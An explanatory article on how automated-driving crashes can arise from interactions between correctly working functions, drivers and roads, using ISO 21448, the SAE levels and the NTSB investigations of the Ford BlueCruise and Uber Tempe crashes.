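# How hazards in automated driving arise from interactions, not only from component failures

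## Failures, interactions and the levels of driving automation

In automated driving, hardware and software do part or all of the work of driving a road vehicle, which includes steering, controlling speed, and watching and reacting to traffic. Simpler forms are ordinary equipment, such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead while the driver steers. The most automated vehicles include driverless taxis. Engineers have traditionally tried to make automated vehicles safe by finding parts that can break, such as a radar, a brake line or a computer, and making them break less often. That work is necessary, but it does not prevent every crash. A car can also crash when every part does what its designers specified, because of how the parts interact with one another, the road, other road users and the person in the driver's seat.

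In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a driver on a motorway has set adaptive cruise control to 110 km/h, but a slow van ahead has held the car to 70 for ten minutes. The driver steers onto an exit ramp while the van stays on the motorway. The radar correctly detects no vehicle ahead, and the cruise control accelerates towards 110, as specified. The ramp ends in a bend that a car can take at 50. The driver has got used to travelling at 70, is looking for the signpost at the end of the ramp, and needs a couple of seconds to notice the acceleration.

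A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to harm if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Here it is a car gaining speed towards a bend. The *mishap* is the harmful event itself, the car leaving the road. Many hazards never lead to a mishap, because on a long, dry ramp, for example, the driver can brake in time. A *component failure* occurs when a part stops doing what its specification says, as when the radar stops detecting objects or the brakes lose pressure. No component failed on the ramp, so this was an *interaction hazard*, which arises from how parts, people and surroundings combine and doesn't require a component failure. It depended on the radar reading, the rule about empty lanes, a speed set ten minutes earlier, the driver's expectation and the shape of the road, and changing any of these would have removed it.

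ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), uses a similar scheme. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's hazardous behaviour. The surrounding scenario and the failure of anyone to regain control only contribute to the harm, so the acceleration is the source, and the bend and the late braking are contributing factors.

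### Why perfect parts do not make a safe car

Suppose a car has *n* parts, and part *i* fails during a trip with probability p_i, independently of the others. All of them survive with probability ∏(1 − p_i), so the chance that at least one fails is

1 − ∏(1 − p_i).

With a hundred parts that each fail once in 100 million trips, this comes to about one in a million. If the parts are perfect, every p_i is zero, the product is 1, and the chance of a failure is exactly zero. But in the ramp example, the car can end up in the ditch even though every p_i is zero.

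There is nothing wrong with the formula. It gives the chance of a failure, and people go wrong when they read it as the chance of a crash. The two are related like this:

P(crash) = P(crash | failure) × P(failure) + P(crash | no failure) × (1 − P(failure)).

Reliability work reduces P(failure). As P(failure) approaches zero, the probability of a crash approaches P(crash | no failure), which does not depend on any p_i. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a part fails on one trip in a million, a tenth of those failures end in a crash, and interactions without any failure cause one further crash per million trips. The total is 1.1 crashes per million trips. Making the parts ten times as reliable would reduce it to 1.01, an improvement of about 8 per cent that would probably cost a great deal of money.

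(It works in the other direction as well. A radar that often dies, but switches the cruise control off with a loud chime when it does, is unreliable and may be fairly safe.)

Adding a term to the formula for each combination of parts would not make it account for interactions, mainly because a pair of parts has no failure rate. The radar and the rule about empty lanes work well together for thousands of kilometres of motorway, and whether they produce a hazard depends on where the car is. The formula would also need many terms, since a hundred parts make 4,950 pairs, even without counting the driver or the road.

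### Perrow, Leveson and what counts as a failure

Interaction has been a theme in the study of accidents since at least the 1980s, but the two best-known accounts differ on the role of component failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow defined a *system accident* as one in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. He expected such accidents in systems where parts affect one another in unplanned ways and where a disturbance spreads from one part to the next before anyone can intervene. He called them "normal" because a system of this kind is likely to have one if it operates for enough years.

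A Perrow accident on the ramp requires broken parts. For example, the switch that cancels cruise control when the driver presses the brake might have failed, and the brake pads might be worn past their limit. The driver would still slow down in time with either fault alone, but with both, the engine pushes against weak brakes and the car runs wide.

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, dropped the requirement that anything be broken. Nancy Leveson is a safety engineer at MIT, and her complaint was that the usual models of accidents trace them to component failure and so promise that reliable components, or plans for their failure, will prevent accidents. She accepts this for the fairly simple electromechanical systems of the past and denies it for complex systems full of software and people. The standard tools date from the earlier period. Fault tree analysis works backwards from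 an accident to the faults that could produce it, and failure modes and effects analysis goes through the parts one at a time and asks how each might fail. Her term for the missing category is the *component interaction accident*, in which the components meet their specifications and the accident comes from their interaction. (STPA, the hazard analysis that she built on this premise, is a search for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts.)

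Setting every p_i to zero rules out the accident with the brake switch and the worn pads, but not the one with the van.

At least, it separates them if "failure" means what it meant above. Perrow used the word more broadly. He counted failures of design, procedures and operators as well as equipment, so the van case could be classed as bad design plus an inattentive operator. This suggests an objection to the whole idea of an interaction hazard. Somebody wrote the specification for the cruise control and left out exit ramps, and that omission could itself be called a failure, made some years before the crash.

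ISO concedes that the limits covered by ISO 21448 could be read as systematic faults, meaning faults built into every copy of a product. This reading has some merit, because after any crash an engineer can write a requirement that would have prevented it. The claim that nothing failed is therefore always relative to the specification at the time of the crash, and it does not excuse the people who wrote that specification.

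But counting a bad specification as a failure does little to help someone prevent the next crash. The cruise control passes a test against its specification, because its behaviour on the ramp is the specified behaviour. Finding the fault requires knowing what the specification should have said, which is the hard part. Nor can anyone supply a sensible p_i for a bad specification, because it doesn't wear out or fail at random. It gives the same wrong result on every such ramp, so the relevant frequency is how often drivers with a high set speed leave the motorway behind a slow van, which is a fact about traffic. It is also unclear which part to blame, because a map of exits in the cruise control would have removed the hazard, and a display that reminds the driver of the set speed, or a gentler bend, might have done so too. If "failure" covers all of these, every crash comes from a failure by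 definition, and the claim no longer helps an engineer decide where to look.

The objection is a fair point about wording, but it doesn't invalidate the category. The narrow definition of component failure is more useful, and the car industry's standards take roughly the same approach.

### How ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide the ground

ISO 26262, the older of the two standards, deals with *functional safety*, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who apply it identify hazards at the vehicle level, set safety goals, and then try to avoid or control the failures that could violate those goals. These failures can be random, such as a failed chip, or systematic, such as a programming mistake present in every car. According to ISO, the standard assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses what happens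 when the system deviates from it.

ISO 21448 covers the cases where that assumption is wrong. It deals with the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), and its key term is *functional insufficiency*, a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the designers asked for. ISO's examples include an incomplete rule for the following distance of adaptive cruise control, which leaves the car too close to the one in front. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical ability, such as the short range of a sensor. Either kind leads to hazardous behaviour when a circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it. The first full edition, published in 2022, extends the scope of a 2019 forerunner to all levels of driving automation.

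Variants of the ramp case sort themselves roughly as follows.

| What happens on the ramp | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| A circuit in the radar fails and the van vanishes from its output | ISO 26262 |
| A coding error keeps the brake pedal from cancelling cruise control | ISO 26262 |
| The specification has no rule for exit ramps | ISO 21448 |
| The radar's field of view is too narrow to follow a van round the bend | ISO 21448 |
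| The driver misreads the display and thinks cruise control is off | ISO 21448 |
| An attacker changes the set speed over the air | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity |

The two standards overlap more than such a table shows. ISO assigns foreseeable misuse, and the effects of weather and other road users, to both.

ISO defines misuse as use in a way that the maker did not intend, and notes that it can come from overconfidence in the system. The definition excludes sabotage and deliberate alterations. In *direct* misuse, the driver helps cause the hazardous behaviour, for instance by switching on a highway function in a town, where the car then drives past a stop sign. *Indirect* misuse doesn't change the system's behaviour but makes the outcome worse. In ISO's example, a driver falls asleep while using a hands-free system that needs constant supervision, so nobody can correct the system if it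 steers wrongly. This counts as misuse whether or not a driver monitoring system (sensors and software that judge whether the driver is attentive) detects it.

ISO also works through a clear case of an interaction hazard, in which two insufficiencies can lead to harm although no part is faulty in the sense of ISO 26262. A car has a highway assistant that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, and a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. The assistant's perception has a weakness that sends the car along a wrong path in certain conditions. The camera also has a weakness, and in certain other conditions it does not detect an inattentive driver. Harm occurs only if the driver is inattentive while both sets of conditions are present. An attentive driver would have corrected the path, and a working check might have roused an inattentive one in time.

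### The SAE levels

Whether a driver who looks away is misusing the car depends on what its makers expect of the driver, which is usually summarised as a number from 0 to 5. The numbers come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the document in 2014. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the document's tenth anniversary, J3016 started as a common technical vocabulary and expanded over time to recognise the human roles. The April 2021 edition is still current, but a replacement has been in preparation since August 2023. This is ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a revision of the technically equivalent text that ISO publishes.

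Three questions are enough to tell most of the levels apart.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who takes over when the system cannot go on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | User |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System | System | System |

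Levels 1 to 4 each have a limited *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the makers designed the system. Level 5 has no such limit, which separates it from Level 4. SAE International calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving". Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is near and the driver has not reacted enough, has no level because it acts only for a moment. A level applies to the feature that is running, not to the car, so the same vehicle might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 parking.

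The hazard at the ramp depends on the level of automation. At Level 1 the driver is steering and so has at least some reason to look at the bend. At Level 2 the system steers as well, and the driver's only protection is to supervise it. At both levels the driver is also responsible for deciding whether the feature should be on. SAE's definitions do not require a Level 1 or 2 feature to enforce the limits of its operational design domain, so a cruise control meant for motorways can stay on after the car has left one. Level 3 and 4 features must enforce their limits. On the approach to a ramp outside its domain, a Level 3 system must issue a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene"), which signals the user to resume driving. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself if nobody responds.

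### What a Level 3 user has to do

Under SAE International's definitions, Level 3 differs from Level 2 in what the system and the person each do, not just in how good the equipment is. While a Level 3 feature is on, the system performs the entire driving task within its domain, including watching the road. The person in the driver's seat is no longer the driver but a "fallback-ready user", who does not have to supervise anything.

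The user must still be qualified and able to drive, and must respond to a takeover request in good time. The user must also respond to *evident vehicle failures*, even if no request comes. SAE's example is a front tyre that bursts in slow traffic, so that the car pulls hard to the left. The user should feel this, take over and get the car onto the shoulder. But the user isn't expected to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror, because the loss isn't apparent and doesn't affect the system's driving. After taking over, the user decides whether to drive on or stop.

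SAE describes the state of mind required of a Level 3 user as *receptive*, which it distinguishes from monitoring. A person can notice a fire alarm without having been monitoring it, and a Level 3 user can notice a takeover request in much the same way.

In return, the system must detect that it is about to leave its domain, or that a failure prevents it from driving reliably, and issue the request early enough for the user to respond properly. It must then be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds", but SAE gives no more exact figure. SAE also leaves fairly open what happens if nobody takes over. Some Level 3 features can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car reaches a safer state without help, for example by pulling onto a free shoulder. Some cars will stop in their lane. SAE requires neither at Level 3. Level 4 mainly adds a guaranteed ability to reach a safe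 stop.

The same conduct can be misuse in one car and proper use in another. Reading a long article on a screen at motorway speed is misuse of a Level 2 feature, but SAE's definition of the user's role allows it at Level 3. SAE's roles are technical, and traffic law may be stricter. Sleeping is misuse at both levels, because a sleeping user cannot be counted on to respond to a takeover request. Where one car offers both levels, the driver's duties change with the mode. ISO lists mode confusion, in which a driver thinks that a function is on when it is off, among the things that can lead directly to a hazard. If the driver believes that Level 3 is running when the car is at Level 2, nobody is watching the road properly, even though every component is working correctly.

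### What the number does not measure

The levels can be criticized for recording what the manufacturer intends rather than what the car can do. SAE International agrees that they do this, and says in a section heading that levels are "Assigned, Rather than Measured". It holds that no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level from its own knowledge of the design, and poor performance does not automatically change it. For example, a feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 after meeting a road it can't handle, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still officially the fallback-ready user.

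Defining the SAE levels by role rather than by test results is defensible, because the driver's job has to be specified before anyone can judge whether the driver did it, and an owner's manual needs a definition that stays fixed. SAE cautions that the levels imply no ranking by merit or sophistication. An airport shuttle on an enclosed track can be Level 4 with quite simple technology, while a Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, faces a much harder problem. For safety, the greater concern is that the table assigns roles without any evidence that people can fill them. "User" in the Level 3 row means that the design requires a user in that role, not that the user will be ready.

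Carmakers also have reasons other than engineering to prefer one level to another. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes the split between the two largely to liability, which it says falls on the manufacturer from Level 3 upwards. S&P Global reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's 7 Series facelift, and expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from the S-Class and EQS. It says carmakers are putting their effort into what the industry calls "Level 2+". J3016 has no such level, and SAE rejects qualified and fractional levels because they blur who is responsible for what. By its definitions, a Level 2+ car is a Level 2 car. Under the UN rules that S&P Global describes, the car may drive hands-free on a highway and start lane changes without the driver's prompting, but the driver must supervise it throughout.

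## How vehicle functions that work as designed can combine into a crash

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, as long as they keep watching the road. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise engaged drove into a stationary car in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph (120 km/h). Eight days later, another Mach-E had a similar crash in Philadelphia. Three people died in the two crashes. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered before impact.

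The fullest account is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Investigators found no mechanical defect in either Ford, and they recovered enough data to compare what Ford designed most of the driving functions to do with what those functions did in the crashes.

### What Ford designed each function to do

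BlueCruise combines lane centring, which steers the car along the middle of its lane, with adaptive cruise control, which slows the car for slower traffic. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), however, the cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told NTSB that it chose this because the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and because needless sudden braking affects the surrounding traffic. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph rule.

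Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that combines radar and camera data, assigns each detection a confidence level from 0 to 5, and brakes only at 5. According to the manual, it works for moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, though darkness and other conditions can make it less effective. But Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach the necessary confidence when the car approaches a stationary vehicle at high speed, at night and with other vehicles manoeuvring nearby. The driver can switch emergency braking off until the next time the car starts, and BlueCruise works without it.

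Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control reads speed limits from road signs and a map and adjusts the cruising speed to them. Drivers can set a tolerance of up to 20 mph above the limit or leave the function off.

The driver monitoring system uses a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver is looking. It counts a driver as distracted after they look away from the road continuously for more than 5 seconds. It then issues a visual alert, usually with a chime, followed by more urgent warnings and finally braking. Even a 0.2-second look at the road resets the timer.

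One could defend each of these limits by pointing to another function. Cruise control can ignore stopped cars if emergency braking will respond to them. Emergency braking can wait for near-certainty if the driver is watching the road, which the camera is meant to check. The camera can allow a four-second glance away from the road if the car handles the traffic in the meantime, which brings the argument back to cruise control.

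### San Antonio

The San Antonio driver showed no signs of intoxication, knew the car well and was driving about 5 mph over the 70 mph limit. He was following directions, shown on the car's central screen, to a charging station. It was 9:48 p.m., and the road was dry, lit and nearly empty. A 1999 Honda CR-V was standing in the middle lane. Investigators could not establish why it had stopped, but its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol concentration about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment.

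The road gave a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The monitoring system had warned the Ford driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the impact and again 8 seconds before it. According to NTSB, he spent the last five seconds as follows:

- 1.4 seconds on the screen, then 0.4 on the road
- 1.6 seconds on the screen, then 0.4 on the road
- 1.0 second on the screen, then 0.2 on the road

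Each of the driver's glances at the road was long enough to reset the timer. Throughout those five seconds, the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. He later told the police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all."

At 74.7 mph, or 33.4 metres per second, the car travelled about 167 metres in those five seconds, and the driver was looking at the screen for roughly 134 of those metres. Even without the reset, the 5-second threshold would be long for this speed. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which NTSB cites, drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard. Reacting for 2 seconds and then braking at 1 g, about the most a car like this can manage on a dry road, would take about 124 metres. A driver who looks down for five seconds when a stopped car is less than about 290 metres ahead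 will look up too late to stop before reaching it, although there may still be room to swerve.

The cruise control worked as designed when it did not slow the car. The driver was speeding slightly, but the same thing would have happened at the legal limit of 70 mph, which is also above the 65 mph threshold.

A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had quickly changed lanes to avoid the Honda, 5 to 15 seconds before the crash by its driver's estimate. NTSB concluded that this was not a *cut-out*, the test engineers' term for when the car in front moves aside and suddenly reveals a stopped one, because the Ford had not been directly behind the Chevrolet. The lane change was still a clue that an attentive driver might have noticed, but it may have happened during the long glance that set off the second alert.

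In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored what the radar and camera detected recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when the police arrived, and the investigation never found out why the data was missing. Other recorders show that emergency braking was switched on but the car never requested it. It is unknown whether the sensors missed the Honda completely or detected it with too little confidence.

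### Philadelphia

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on a stretch of Interstate 95 where roadworks had lowered the speed limit from 55 mph to 45. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, and both other drivers died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08, and thought she was probably using her phone.

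The monitoring system recorded with high confidence that she was looking through the windscreen for the whole of the last five seconds. A still image from its camera, taken 2 seconds before the impact, shows her hand around a dark object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later recreated her posture in another Mach-E. They found that the camera, which points at the driver's face from the steering column, could not capture an object held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The system classified the test driver's gaze as on the road whenever he looked at a phone held there, but correctly classified it as off the road when he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone in place.

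Speed assistance was probably off. No recorder in the car stores its status, so NTSB inferred this from the car's speed, which was more than 20 mph above the 45 mph limit. The inference depends on the camera having read the roadside signs, which were clearly visible and which take priority over the map in the system. If the camera had missed them, the system would have used the map's old limit of 55 mph, and a tolerance of 20 mph would have allowed 75 mph.

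If speed assistance had been on and had read the signs, it would have held the car to at most 65 mph, the speed above which the cruise control no longer slows for stationary vehicles. With a smaller tolerance, the car would have been clearly below that threshold, and the cruise control could at least have responded to the Elantra if the sensors had recognised it. An optional setting in speed assistance therefore helped determine whether the cruise control's exception for stationary vehicles applied. The roadworks made no difference to BlueCruise, because the narrowed lanes were still wide enough for hands-free driving and a lower speed limit affects the system only when speed assistance is on.

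In this crash the module recorded what the sensors detected, but only for the last two seconds. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before the impact, the combined radar and camera data showed a moving vehicle about 71 metres ahead and roughly 5 metres to the right. This was probably a Hyundai Genesis, whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. The Elantra was closer, about 64 metres away, but the system had not detected it. For the next second or so the record shows no vehicle at all. At 0.4 seconds it shows a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0 out of 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

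The Genesis might have hidden the Elantra from the Ford driver until very late. The NTSB could not tell, because two seconds of data do not show when the Genesis left the lane. Without other traffic in the way, the Elantra would have been visible for about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed and nearly 8 seconds at the posted limit.

| Function | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Lane centring | Kept the car in the Honda's lane | Kept the car in the Elantra's lane |
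| Cruise control | Held about 75 mph | Held 71 to 72 mph |
| Emergency braking | On, requested no braking | On, requested no braking |
| Collision warning | Not recorded | Requested in the last 0.2 seconds |
| Speed assistance | Unknown | Probably off |
| Driver monitoring | Two alerts, then classified the driver as attentive | One alert, then classified the driver as attentive |

### Why the safeguards missed together

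A car with several safeguards looks very safe if one multiplies their chances of missing. Suppose that cruise control, emergency braking and the driver each miss one stopped car in a hundred. If the misses were independent, all three would miss the same car one time in a million. The correct formula is

P(all miss) = P(C) × P(E | C) × P(D | C and E),

where C, E and D are misses by the cruise control, the emergency braking and the driver. At 75 mph P(C) is 1, because Ford specified it that way. From what Ford told the investigators, P(E | C) must also be high in the dark, and 0.9 will do as a guess. Even if the driver still misses only one in a hundred, the result is 9 in a thousand, which is 9,000 times the first figure. The same circumstances (high speed, a stationary target, darkness) weaken both functions at once, so the second one adds little protection exactly where the first is missing.

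A driver may be more likely to miss something on the road when the car keeps its own lane and speed, because it is easier to read a screen for several seconds at a time. The driver-monitoring system is supposed to compensate for this.

The San Antonio crash is harder to attribute to bad driving alone than the Philadelphia crash. In Philadelphia, a drunk driver who was probably on her phone was going 27 mph over the limit. She might well have hit something in a car with no automation, so that crash is weak evidence on its own. In San Antonio, the driver was apparently sober, close to the speed limit and on a road that Ford had approved for hands-free driving, and the monitoring system detected no inattention in the last five seconds before the crash. Nobody can know whether he would have watched the screen so much if he had been steering.

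### Causes and recommendations

NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. In San Antonio, it attributed this failure to distraction, likely by the navigation display, that stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise. The contributing factors were the inability of the car's systems to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane. In Philadelphia, NTSB attributed the failure to alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, likely by the phone, that stemmed from overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. Speeding and what the agency called Ford's inadequate integration of speed assistance with BlueCruise also contributed.

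The agency made six new recommendations. Two are for Ford:

- The driver monitoring system in new cars should warn about short glances that add up over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and issue its alerts at intervals that keep the driver's eyes off the road for as little time as possible.
- BlueCruise should require emergency braking to be on, and speed assistance should use tolerances that suit the road, the traffic and the system's abilities.

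Three other recommendations are for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, to require similar driver monitoring in every new Level 2 car, recording of Level 2 data, and automatic notice of crashes to the manufacturer. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks late, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month late, from the investigators. The last recommendation is for the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines on Level 2 systems, including which safety functions should run together and what top speed the system as a whole can support.

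Not all of these measures would have helped in the two crashes. Requiring emergency braking would have changed nothing, because it was already on in both. Counting short glances probably would have produced another warning in San Antonio. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars, looks for a warning when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and the count resets only after the driver's eyes have been back on the road for 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. It is less certain that he would have acted on another warning, since he had already received two.

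Stronger emergency braking could have made serious or fatal injury much less likely. A US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires them to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, by day and by night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate. NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that began braking 146 feet (45 metres) before the obstacle would hit it at about 39 mph. According to crash research cited by NTSB, the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 76 per cent in an impact at 74 mph and less than 1 per cent at 39 mph.

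### The Uber crash in Tempe

A crash six years earlier had a similar structure but involved different technology. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber intended the system to eventually drive without human help, but during testing an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

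The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph and was about 110 metres away, several times the distance it needed to stop. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. It could not classify her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

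The wrong labels would have mattered less if the software had kept track of her movement. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions every time the classification changed. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. As the woman walked steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, some standing still and some travelling along the next lane. For more than four seconds, none of its predictions led the car to brake.

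At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that Herzberg was in the car's path and that the car could not steer around her. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point, which it called *action suppression*, to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained, and braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the system to sound an alert and slow the car gradually in that situation instead of braking fully, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² without the delay would have reduced the impact speed to around 20 mph.

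The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and their commands could conflict. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking active. The car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television programme on her phone until about a second before the impact. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. Uber relied on the same person to make up for the delay, the mild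 response to an unavoidable collision and the disabled Volvo braking.

### Design choices and defects

CNN's Skores reported in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that a Ford spokesperson responded to the BlueCruise findings by saying the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Under the narrow definition of component failure, this fairly summarizes the evidence about the functions that drove the cars. The recording module in San Antonio malfunctioned, but it did not help cause the crash.

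NTSB nevertheless refers to "implementation deficiencies", which is compatible with the functions having worked as designed. Ford chose the 65 mph exception, the rule that a glance resets the timer, and the optional speed assistance with its 20 mph tolerance. The monitoring system's inability to tell a raised phone from the road was a performance limit. Under ISO 21448, these are functional insufficiencies.

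In Tempe, Uber chose the one-second delay, the disabling of the Volvo's braking and the use of a single operator. The missing provision for people away from crosswalks was a gap in the specification. The discarded movement history is harder to classify. It would be a systematic fault under ISO 26262 if Uber had specified continuous tracking and a programmer had implemented it incorrectly. NTSB described it as the way the system worked, which makes it an insufficiency too, but it had no obvious benefit, and "defect" seems a reasonable word for it in ordinary speech. The other decisions had a purpose. The delay reduced false braking, and disabling the Volvo's braking prevented it from conflicting with another braking system.

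### Why testing the functions together is hard

The obvious remedy is to test functions in combination. A set of *n* functions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and, if each can be on or off, 2^n combinations.

| Functions | Pairs | On/off combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,824 |

At one test per minute, the 435 pairs would take a little over seven hours, and the billion combinations about 2,000 years.

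The exponential figure overstates the problem in one respect, because it includes many combinations that cannot occur. While BlueCruise is running, cruise control, lane centring, collision warning and driver monitoring are always on. The driver can only turn emergency braking on or off, turn speed assistance on or off, and choose whether to drive hands-free. That leaves a manageable eight combinations.

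But all eight combinations would probably look fine on an empty test track in daylight. The San Antonio crash also required a speed above 65 mph, a stationary car, darkness and a driver who glanced up briefly at the wrong moments. Ten such conditions, simplified to yes or no, would turn the eight combinations into 8,192, and the true number would be higher because speed and glance length can take many values. Testing conditions in pairs requires fewer tests but can miss a hazard that needs three or four conditions at once. An engineer might test high speed with a stationary car in daylight, a stationary car in the dark at low speed, and a distracted driver on an empty road. These tests would cover several of the relevant pairs without recreating the crash.

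The Mach-E did well in the published tests of the time, but its crashes happened at 72 and 75 mph, well above the speeds tested with a stopped car. In that scenario, NHTSA's rating programme tested emergency braking at up to 25 mph and collision warnings at up to 45 mph, while Euro NCAP tested at up to about 50 mph.

More test runs alone would not solve the problem, because each function can meet its own specification in every run, as the cruise control on the exit ramp did. In a re-creation of the last five seconds in San Antonio, holding the speed above 65 mph and resetting the timer at each glance would both count as correct behaviour. An engineer could fail the car only by using a requirement for the whole vehicle, for example that it must not approach a stopped car at full speed while its driver is looking at a screen.

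## When the road exposes a limit of the system

An engineer who has written a requirement for the whole vehicle still has to choose the roads, weather and traffic in which to test it. A car that stops for every obstacle on a dry track may miss one with a low sun behind it. ISO 21448 describes how an otherwise harmless limit can cause injury in circumstances like this.

### From a limit to an injury

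The chain starts with a functional insufficiency, which is in the car when it leaves the factory and has no effect by itself. When the car meets a triggering condition, the insufficiency makes the whole vehicle behave hazardously. Harm follows if there is something to hit and nobody regains control in time.

In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception software. The triggering condition is whatever makes this sign look like a vehicle, perhaps its angle or the light. On an empty road, the braking only frightens the occupants, but if a lorry is close behind, avoiding a collision depends on the lorry driver's reactions.

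A car meets many such conditions, so the total rate of harm is a sum over them:

rate of harm = Σ λ_i × h_i × u_i

Here λ_i is how often the car meets condition *i*, h_i is the chance that it then behaves hazardously, and u_i is the chance that nobody brings the situation under control before it causes harm. The numbers below are invented and describe a motorway feature over a million hours of driving.

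| Condition | Times met (λ) | Hazardous behaviour (h) | Not controlled (u) | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign that resembles a vehicle | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.1 |
| Low sun in the camera | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.2 |
| Vehicle towed backwards | 100 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 | 1.0 |

The total is 1.3 harmful events per million hours, and the rarest condition causes about three-quarters of them. Completely solving the problems with signs and sun would still leave 1.0 per million hours.

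Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, derived a fuller version of this sum, which gives an upper limit because a trip on which two conditions coincide counts twice. They proposed it after finding that the standard's worked example follows a single hazardous behaviour to a single harm, although most harms can come about in several ways. In their example, ice on the roof of a lorry can lead to injury in two ways, both of which belong in the sum for injuries from ice. A car whose sensors cannot make out the ice may follow too closely and be unable to avoid it when it falls, while a car that detects the falling ice may swerve badly and hit it anyway.

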